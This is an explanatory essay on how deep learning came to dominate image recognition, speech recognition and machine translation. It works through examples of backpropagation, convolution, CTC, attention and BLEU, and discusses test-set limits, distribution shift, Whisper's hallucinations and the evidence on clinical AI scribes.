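# Deep learning in translation, speech recognition and image captioning, and its promised use in medicine and trading

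## What is deep learning, and what was expected of it in 2017?

Deep learning is a way of programming computers by example. Engineers build a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They give it examples along with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network's answers come close to the right ones. This replaces writing rules for telling a cat from a dog or turning a French sentence into an English one. "Deep" means only that the network has many layers. In a published conversation, Yann LeCun recalls that he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "rebranded" neural networks as deep learning some fifteen years earlier, while trying to revive interest in them (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Between 2010 and 2017, deep learning became the dominant method in speech recognition, machine translation and image captioning, which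 is the automatic writing of a sentence that describes a picture.

In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, an April 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, Knight (2017) wrote that deep learning was already widely used for image captioning, voice recognition and language translation. There was now hope, he wrote, that the same techniques would diagnose deadly diseases and make million-dollar trading decisions. But he argued that this "won't happen—or shouldn't happen" unless people find ways of making such techniques "more understandable to their creators and accountable to their users". Otherwise it would be hard to predict the systems' failures, which he considered inevitable.

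"Won't happen" is a forecast that hospitals and trading firms could refute by adopting systems nobody understands, whereas "shouldn't happen" is advice, which adoption would not refute. The article also doesn't clearly separate present use from hope. Further down, Knight writes that deep learning already guides key decisions in medicine and finance, but the medical systems he describes in any detail, including Deep Patient, which predicted illness from hospital records, were still research projects. The translation in MIT Technology Review's *AI and bias* (2018), a Japanese collection, presents diagnosis and trading as current uses, though "hope" seems more accurate for 2017.

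The hope had some basis. Four months before Knight's article, The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) described users' surprise at how good Google's translation service had suddenly become. At the end of 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus acknowledged the progress in speech and image recognition and noted the popular press's enthusiasm, but he also raised ten concerns about the method. In *Deep Learning*, he argues that it needs to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

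### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out other numbers. The first layer consists of simple units, or neurons, each of which multiplies every input by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the results. The neuron then applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, very often "if the sum is negative, output zero". The outputs of the first layer are the inputs of the second, and so on up to the last layer, whose outputs are the answer. Without the fixed rule, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

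Training means finding good weights. It needs a loss, a single number for how wrong the network's answer is on an example. For each weight one can then ask how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. The answer is a slope, which mathematicians call the gradient when they take all the weights together. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

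new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

where the learning rate sets the size of the step.

The smallest network with two layers has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. In this example, the input is 2 and the right answer is 1. The first weight is 0.5, so the hidden neuron outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1. The second weight is 0.6, so the network's answer is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the loss is the squared error, it is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

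The calculation now runs backwards from the answer. The slope of the loss with respect to the answer is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. The second weight multiplies the hidden neuron's output, which is 1, so its slope is −0.8 × 1 = −0.8. The first weight is further back, so its slope is −0.8 times the second weight (0.6) times the input (2), or −0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.596 and the second from 0.6 to 0.68. The network's new answer is about 0.81, which reduces the loss from 0.16 to about 0.036.

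This backward pass is called backpropagation. It is efficient because each layer reuses the slopes from the layer above it, so a single pass computes the slope for every weight in the network. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) traces the method to a mid-1980s publication that showed how to train a network with many layers, and says that nearly every recent advance in AI depends on backpropagation.

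A network that sorts pictures into categories differs from the toy mainly in its last step, which turns the network's final numbers into one probability per category. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

### Convolution and the ImageNet contest of 2012

A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, so a single neuron connected to all of them would need 120,000 weights. It would also have to learn what an edge looks like separately for every place it might appear. Convolution solves both problems by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and computing the same weighted sum at every position. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights.

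Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9 and the filter is (−1, 0, 1). At each position, the filter subtracts the left-hand pixel from the right-hand one, giving the outputs 0, 8, 8, 0. The output is large where dark meets light and zero where brightness stays the same, so the filter detects edges. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to combinations of edges. Knight explains that in a system that recognises dogs, the lower layers detect outlines and colour, higher ones fur or eyes, and the top layer the whole dog.

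Before 2012, most systems for recognising objects used hand-designed features, such as the edge filters that engineers had known how to write for decades. A specialist decided which properties of an image to measure, and a fairly simple program learned to sort images by those measurements. The program could never use a property that the specialist had not thought of. In a convolutional network, the numbers in the filters are weights, and backpropagation adjusts them in every layer at once to reduce the loss. Learning the filters this way requires many examples. Learning machines of this kind remained marginal in the field in the 1960s and 1970s, and Knight credits the later revival of interest partly to large datasets. By the 1990s, neural networks could read handwritten characters.

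ImageNet supplied the examples for object recognition. It is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns they depict. Starting in 2010, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, which they describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Each program had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. The main measure was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five best guesses.

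*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network behind the winning entry of 2012. The network had 60 million weights, with five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. Among entries trained only on the organisers' pictures, the winner had a top-5 error of 16.42%, almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's 26.17%, according to *Deep Image* (2015). The runner-up, ISI, relied on hand-designed features and was less than one point ahead of the third team, which had 26.98%. A year later the best entry had an error of 11.7%, according to *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013).

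A contest compares whole systems, so the result does not show how much of the gap came from learned features and how much from the size of the network or the hardware that made that size feasible. This hardly mattered in practice, because learning the features from a million labelled photographs worked much better than designing them.

### What a test score covers

All these percentages come from photographs that the networks were not trained on. They would mean little otherwise, because a network with millions of weights can store its examples instead of learning anything general from them. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, ran into this problem when they tried to teach a language model to add. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that their models at first memorised the sums they had been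 given and failed on new ones.

Researchers therefore split their data into three parts. They use a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to help choose between versions of the network, and a test set, which they should leave alone until the end, to score the chosen version. The 2012 contest had 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The organisers withheld the test labels so that no team could tune its program to them directly.

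With 100,000 test images, chance has almost no effect on the score, and the statistical margin on an error of 16.4% is about a quarter of a percentage point either way. That margin applies only to photographs of the same kind. Russakovsky and colleagues took their pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines, and gathered the additional test pictures using some of the same procedures as ImageNet itself. The score is therefore an excellent estimate of the error on similar pictures, but it is almost no guide to the error on images from a night-time security camera, because none were sampled.

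Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Ordinary changes can cause it. It occurs when a speech recogniser trained on people reading aloud in a quiet room is used in a car, or when interest rates move outside the range in a trading model's training data.

How much harm a shift does depends on what the network has learned. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, "green below" is a good predictor of "cow", and training will exploit it because doing so reduces the loss. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), citing work by Beery and colleagues, reports that the typical symptom is a different prediction for the same object when its surroundings change. Knight describes how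 researchers at Google ran an image recogniser in reverse to produce pictures of what it had learned to recognise, and its pictures of dumbbells showed them with a human arm attached.

Test photographs from the same source contain the same grass and the same arms, so a shortcut also raises the test score, and the fault stays hidden until the data change. In 2011 the organisers of ImageNet added a task in which programs also had to mark where the object was, to check, as Russakovsky and colleagues put it, whether programs learned the object itself "rather than its image context". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's apparently separate problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. They add that psychologists and educators know related problems in animals and students, which suggests that the tendency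 is common to learning in general.

### Scores for a medical test

A single error rate is a poor summary in medicine because missing a cancer and alarming a healthy person are different mistakes. Doctors use sensitivity, the share of sick people whom a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. If the model flags 90 of the 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, its specificity is also 90%. The other 90 healthy patients get a false alarm, so half of the 180 people it flags are healthy.

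In a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 are sick, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. Only one in twelve of the people it flags has the disease.

Most models give a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged as sick. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two sick patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

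The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still be useless as installed. If a new scanner halved every score in the example, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a clinic with its threshold at 0.5 would flag nobody.

### Opacity

Since test scores don't show how a network will perform on data of another kind, it would help to look inside the network and see what it relies on. The obstacle is opacity, which means that people, including a model's makers, cannot say why it gave a particular output, even when nothing about it is secret. Krizhevsky and colleagues could have printed out all 60 million weights without anyone being able to tell from them why a certain photograph was labeled a leopard. Knight opens his article with an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a human. If the car had one day sat still at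 a green light, its engineers might have struggled to find the reason. Tommi Jaakkola, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Knight that one might understand a very small network, but hardly one with thousands of units in each of perhaps hundreds of layers.

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* had argued in 2016, much as Knight did, that because nobody knows quite how these networks work, nobody can predict when they might fail. That doesn't quite follow. Engineers can predict how often a system will fail without knowing why, by counting its errors on a fair sample of the cases it will meet. But this count doesn't give them the error rate on kinds of cases missing from the sample. How much Knight's condition matters therefore depends on the use. It matters least where fresh test data are easy to get and conditions are stable, and most where new cases come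 to differ from the test set and each mistake is serious, as is broadly true of both medicine and trading.

Accountability is a separate reason to require that models be explainable, and it mattered greatly to people who had to answer for decisions. In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, recalls asking analysts whether they would use a model that forecast political instability or disease outbreaks. They were keen, but their answer depended on whether they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to develop AI whose decisions users could understand and "appropriately trust", according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

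Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, told Knight that people cannot fully explain themselves either, and that the reasons they offer are probably incomplete. That is true of doctors and traders too. But hospitals have long experience of how doctors make mistakes, such as when they are tired, and use second opinions and supervision to guard against them. In 2017 nobody had comparable experience of the mistakes a neural network would make on a ward.

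## How did machines learn to recognise speech, and where do they still get it wrong?

Speech is harder to set up as a learning problem than photographs. Each picture in the ImageNet contest had one right label, while a recording contains a string of words. People also talk at different speeds, and usually nobody has marked where each word begins.

### The older pipeline

From the 1970s, engineers dealt with this by splitting the job into parts. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe the design that most recognisers still had at the time. A program first cut the recording into short overlapping frames, typically one every 10 milliseconds, and reduced each frame to a few dozen numbers that summarise its sound. It then searched for the words that made this product as large as possible:

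P(sound | words) × P(words)

The language model provides the second factor, the probability of a word sequence before the program has considered any sound. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, but the first is far more common in text, so the language model gives it a higher probability.

Calculating the first factor takes two components, a hidden Markov model and an acoustic model. The hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, usually three for each speech sound (roughly its beginning, middle and end). At every frame the chain either stays in the same state or moves to the next, with a certain probability for each, so one chain can match both a drawn-out "no" and a short one. The states are "hidden" because the program has to infer them from the sound. The acoustic model supplies the probability of a frame's numbers given each state. Speech sounds change with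 their neighbours, so engineers defined different states for the "t" in "tree" and the "t" in "tea", and one system for telephone conversations had 9,304 states.

The acoustic model was normally a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, with 40 per state in that telephone system. With enough curves, a mixture can match any distribution, but it may need a great many. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points close to the surface of a sphere. The right kind of model can describe them with a few numbers, whereas a mixture has to cover the whole surface with small blobs. They believe speech is similar, because a speaker produces it by varying relatively few things. The usual mixtures also gained little from considering several frames together, because they work best when their input numbers are unrelated, and neighbouring frames are very similar.

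### Replacing the Gaussian mixtures

Researchers score a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a doctor says the eight words "the patient has no history of chest pain", and the transcript reads "patient has a history of chest pain today". "The" is missing, "a" has replaced "no", and "today" is extra, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. All three errors count equally, although losing "the" is harmless and replacing "no" with "a" reverses the meaning.

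In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model and the language model. On a test of telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

Their network took in eleven frames at once and put out a probability for each of the 9,304 states. This is the probability of the state given the sound, but the hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state. Dividing the first by how common the state is in the training data gives the second, apart from a factor that is the same for every state and so doesn't affect the result. The network also needed a state label for every frame of its training data. The old recogniser provided these labels by working out the most likely state for each frame of the transcribed recordings.

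Hinton and colleagues list error rates for several intermediate versions, which help to show where the improvement came from. A network with a single hidden layer and one frame of input had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the mixtures. Adding the five frames on either side lowered it to 25.7%. Arranging about the same number of weights in seven hidden layers lowered it to 19.6%, so depth helped a great deal even when the network was no bigger. Most of the remaining gain came from using the new network to relabel the training frames. This fits the experience of researchers two decades earlier, who tried networks with one hidden layer and found the benefit too small to displace the mixtures.

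The 2012 article was a joint statement by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and it compared the two methods on five tasks:

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with mixtures | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
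| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (trained on more speech) | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The network made fewer errors in every comparison, but its lead on broadcast news was little more than one percentage point, and on YouTube it still got nearly half the words wrong. The groups were testing their own networks, but they compared them with strong systems, including Google's full system for voice input. At first they thought "pretraining", in which each layer learns from unlabelled sound before the main training starts, was very important. They later concluded that most of the gain came from using the neighbouring frames and predicting the thousands of context-dependent states. Pretraining lowered the error rate on the telephone task by less than one percentage point.

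### Did Microsoft reach human parity?

Five years later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that a Microsoft system combining many networks had matched professional transcribers. In the revised version of February 2017, the system had a word error rate of 5.8% on the Switchboard part of a standard test, against 5.9% for the transcribers. On the other part, CallHome, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. The Switchboard part contains about 21,400 words, so the system made about twenty fewer errors there than the transcribers.

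To measure the human error rate, Microsoft included the test recordings in its weekly batch to a commercial transcription firm, without telling the firm that they were a test. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The resulting error rate is a reasonable measure of ordinary professional work, but people can make fewer errors when they take more care.

In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) showed how much better careful transcribers could do. They worked mainly at IBM, which had a competing system and therefore an interest in disputing Microsoft's claim. They commissioned three transcribers with good records, who played the recordings several times, and a fourth who checked the results. The best checked transcript had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's advantage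 on CallHome didn't depend on picking the best transcriber, since even the weakest of the three had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers. The difference was mostly that Microsoft's transcribers left out more short words. They dropped "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times in IBM's best transcript. Xiong and colleagues had themselves suggested that pressure to work fast might explain such omissions.

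IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. By 2017, machines were close to careful human transcribers on Switchboard but made about 50% more errors than they did on CallHome.

The contents of the test explain much of this difference. The Switchboard part is about two hours of English telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. The Switchboard score therefore depends partly on how well the networks had learned these speakers' voices. CallHome consists of more casual calls between friends and relatives, while nearly all the training data resembled Switchboard. This distribution shift reduced the machines' accuracy more than the people's. Neither part tests speech recognition in meetings or in languages other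 than English.

An average over speakers can also hide large differences between groups. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on Black and white Americans and found higher error rates for the Black speakers. The CallHome result suggests that distribution shift may be part of the reason. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues found that African American users had difficulty getting devices to act on what they meant and felt "othered" when the devices failed.

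### From sound to text in one network

The Microsoft system still had the parts of the old pipeline, including a hidden Markov model, a pronunciation dictionary and training data labelled frame by frame. End-to-end recognition avoids most of this by training a single network to turn sound into text.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Hannun explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), is one way to turn frames of audio into text. At each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank, written here as "_". To get the text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. The six frames "c c a _ t t" become "cat", and so do "_ c a a t _". A blank between two identical letters keeps them from being merged, so "h e l _ l o" becomes "hello", whereas "h e l l o o" becomes "helo".

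Training needs only the recording and its transcript, because CTC adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that produce the right text. Take a recording of two frames whose transcript is "a", and suppose that at both frames the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three sequences produce "a":

- "a a", with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- "a _", with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
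- "_ a", with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The total is 0.64, so the loss, its negative logarithm, is about 0.45. The only other sequence, two blanks, has a probability of 0.36 and produces no text. It is the most probable single sequence, so a program that took the most likely symbol at each frame would output nothing, even though "a" is the more probable text.

With 100 frames and 50 letters, there are around 10^40 sequences. The program can still add them up quickly, because it merges sequences that have reached the same letter at the same frame.

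One weakness of CTC is that it treats the letters as independent of one another, given the sound. Hannun gives the example of someone saying "triple A", which could correctly be written as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the second should almost certainly be "A" too, but CTC cannot make one choice depend on the other. Engineers usually compensate by adding a separate language model.

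In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder turns the recording into numbers, and the decoder produces the text piece by piece. The decoder chooses each piece using the text so far and the encoder's numbers, which it weights by a mechanism called attention. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the decoder learns which words tend to follow which, and so also acts as a language model.

The best-known recogniser of this kind is Whisper, which OpenAI presented in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). According to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, about 2,200 times as much as Seide and colleagues used. Many of the transcripts contained mistakes, but the recordings covered many languages, accents and kinds of background noise. Without further training, Whisper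 often did about as well on standard tests as systems tuned for those tests.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Because the decoder has learned which words are likely to come next, it can produce fluent text that has no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to find or understand words. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that 38% of these hallucinations (roughly fifty transcripts) were harmful, for instance because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

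Hallucinations, or invented text, do not affect all speakers equally. Koenecke and colleagues found more of them in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and people who struggle to find words are likely to pause more. A low average word error rate can hide hallucinations, because one invented sentence in a hundred clips adds little to it. For a recording with no speech, the rate is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

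Researchers have started to test speech recognisers on sound without speech, where any text is an error. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper's large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of such clips. Much of it was repeated acknowledgements, applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles, which suggests that the decoder was reproducing common lines from its training transcripts. The rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same version on their own test set.

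They also found that the numbers inside Whisper's encoder differ between recordings that lead to hallucinations and those that don't. Shifting these numbers while the model was running reduced the hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33%, though accuracy on real speech fell slightly. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

Newer recognisers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings. The study's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also assembled the test set, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

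*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that Whisper's defects can also spread to smaller recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, that developers have trained on its transcripts. The defects don't always carry over in full, though, as *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

### Taking notes in the clinic

Clinical conversations are difficult for speech recognisers because people interrupt each other, answer in one or two words and use the names of drugs. *Decoding disparities* compared four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients. The most accurate, Amazon's general-purpose recogniser, had an average word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. Whisper's median was 84%. These rates count a correctly recognised word as an error if the system assigned it to the wrong speaker, which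 happened often in short exchanges. Amazon's error rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% for those of more than eleven. Amazon's medical version did better on medical names but still got 46% of them wrong.

Doctors nevertheless use the technology on a large scale through AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. At one large health system, over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million patient encounters within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*.

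Estimates of how much time AI scribes save depend strongly on how researchers measure it. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared real emergency visits with and without a scribe and found a saving of 72.6 seconds per visit, or 28%, after adjusting for differences between patients. But the scribes were not assigned at random, so doctors may have used them for visits that were easier to write up for reasons the adjustment didn't cover.

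The time that digital scribes appear to save can shrink considerably when their users are compared with physicians who don't have one. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which those with a scribe reduced their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter, while colleagues without one went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. The scribe can therefore account for about 0.2 minutes, or twelve seconds, of the half-minute improvement. The same review reports a saving of 1.8 minutes per visit among 19 clinicians, but they used their scribe in more than 60% of visits, and the study had no comparable group without one.

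Randomised evidence for scribes is stronger on doctors' well-being than on speed. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire, by 2.83 and 2.69 points, and DAX also reduced the workload they reported. A separate study at several sites found that scribes saved 13.4 minutes of work in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled appointments, which is useful but much less than the simulation suggested.

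There is less evidence on mistakes. According to the same review, scribes' notes have contained hallucinations and omissions, and their quality and effects on patients need further evaluation. *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the hallucinations that occur in real speech. That may be true of a bizarre sentence, but a plausible symptom that the patient never mentioned is harder to spot, and nothing on the page shows that something has been left out. Doctors in the simulated visits also had to spend time reviewing and editing the drafts, and the visits were not significantly shorter despite the large saving on documentation.

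## How did machine translation become usable, and how good is it now?

Whisper's encoder-decoder design came from machine translation. Translation is harder than transcription in one way, because the output words often come in a different order from the input words. A program can't ignore word order, because the same words can mean different things when rearranged. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the example of "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist".

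### Translating phrase by phrase

For about a decade before 2016, most leading systems were phrase-based. Engineers collected millions of sentences with their human translations, and a program built a table of phrases by counting how often each short run of words in one language corresponded to each run in the other. The system cut a new sentence into phrases from this table, tried different translations and orders, and kept the highest-scoring combination. As in the older speech recognisers, a language model raised the score of word sequences that were common in the target language.

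Phrase-based systems did badly when translation required moving a word far from its original position. In the German sentence "Ich habe das Buch, das du mir gegeben hast, gelesen" ("I have read the book that you gave me"), "gelesen" ("read") comes last, eight words after "habe" ("have"), but in English it belongs near the beginning. The systems penalised long moves because allowing them freely would have produced far too many possible word orders, so they often left such verbs in the wrong place or dropped them.

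### A whole sentence in one list of numbers

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced the phrase table with two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. The final state has to represent the entire sentence. The decoder starts from that state and writes the translation word by word, taking account of the words it has already written.

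At each step the decoder gives a probability to every word it knows. *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2015) sets out how these add up to a score for a translation y of a sentence x:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …

Suppose the right translation is "the cat sleeps" and the decoder gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole translation has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. During training, engineers feed the source sentence to the encoder and the correct translation to the decoder, and backpropagation carries the loss through both networks. They don't have to define phrases or write rules about word order.

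On a test of English-to-French translation, Sutskever and colleagues' network scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. When they used the network to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system, the score rose to 36.5, close to but still below the best result at the time.

### How attention works

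The encoder's final state has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, although Sutskever and colleagues had reported no difficulty with long sentences. A year later, *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* cited several groups that had found the proposed remedy, attention, to be crucial.

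Attention lets the decoder look back at the source sentence each time it chooses a word. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every source word. A small network compares the decoder's current state with the vector hⱼ of each source word and gives the word a score eⱼ. The next formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

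The decoder then receives the weighted average of the vectors:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Take the French phrase "le chat noir", which means "the black cat". The decoder has written "the" and now needs "black", so it should look mainly at the third French word. With made-up scores and vectors of only two numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Source word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Vector |
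|---|---|---|---|---|
| le | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (1, 0) |
| chat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 2) |
| noir | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (3, 1) |

The weighted average is (2.57, 1.07), which is close to the vector for "noir". Once the decoder has written "black", its state changes, which changes the scores, and most of the weight can move to "chat". The network therefore handles the change of word order without a rule about French adjectives.

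The system learns which words correspond without anyone labeling them. Every source word gets some weight, and a small change in a weight causes a small change in the loss, so backpropagation can train the scoring network with the rest of the system. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the learned correspondences agreed well with their intuition. Their system translated English to French about as well as the best phrase-based system.

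### Google's switch in 2016

In late 2016, Google moved its translation service to an encoder-decoder network with attention, and the improvement surprised users. Much of the work went into making the method practical. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the network broke rare words into smaller pieces so it could translate words missing from its vocabulary. Training took roughly a week on many processors, and storing the weights less precisely made the network fast enough for a public service.

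Google reported that its new system made about 60% fewer translation errors than its old phrase-based system on several popular language pairs. It based this figure on average ratings, not a count of mistakes. People scored translations by the old system, the new system and human translators, and the figure is the share of the gap between the old system and the humans that the new system closed. If the old system averaged 4.0, the new system 4.6 and the humans 5.0, the reduction would be 60%. The sentences the raters saw were isolated and fairly simple. The results were strong evidence that the new system was much better than the old one, but much weaker evidence for Google's other claim, that on some test sets it approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators.

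### The Transformer

A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word of a sentence until it has finished the forty-ninth. This makes poor use of graphics processors, which are fast only when they can do thousands of calculations at once. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout.

In a Transformer, words also attend to the other words in their own sentence. From each word's vector, the network calculates three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To score one word against another, it multiplies the first word's query by the second word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It scales the scores down, turns them into weights with the formula above, and replaces each word's vector with the weighted average of the values. The network does this in several successive layers. Information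 from the first word can reach the fiftieth in one step instead of forty-nine.

Training is fast because none of these calculations within a layer has to wait for another. The correct translation is already known during training, so even the decoder can work on all its positions at once, as long as the program hides the later words from each position. When translating new text, the decoder still has to write one piece at a time. One drawback is that attention by itself does not account for word order, so engineers have to add numbers that mark each word's position. Without them, the virus and the scientist would be interchangeable. Another drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, from 2,500 for 50 words to 10,000 for 100.

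The design spread far beyond translation, and today's general-purpose language models are mostly Transformers that consist of a decoder alone.

### What BLEU measures

Engineers need a score they can calculate thousands of times without paying human raters. BLEU counts how many of the single words in the machine's output also occur in a human reference translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares p₁ to p₄ like this:

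BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, B equals exp(1 − r/c) if c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference translation is "do not take this medicine with alcohol" and the machine writes "do take this medicine with alcohol". All six of the machine's words match the reference, as do four of its five pairs of adjacent words, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. After the penalty for the missing word, its BLEU score is about 67, which is very high, even though the sentence means the opposite of the reference. "Avoid alcohol while on this drug" is a good translation but scores 0 because it shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, where such scoring errors partly cancel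 out.

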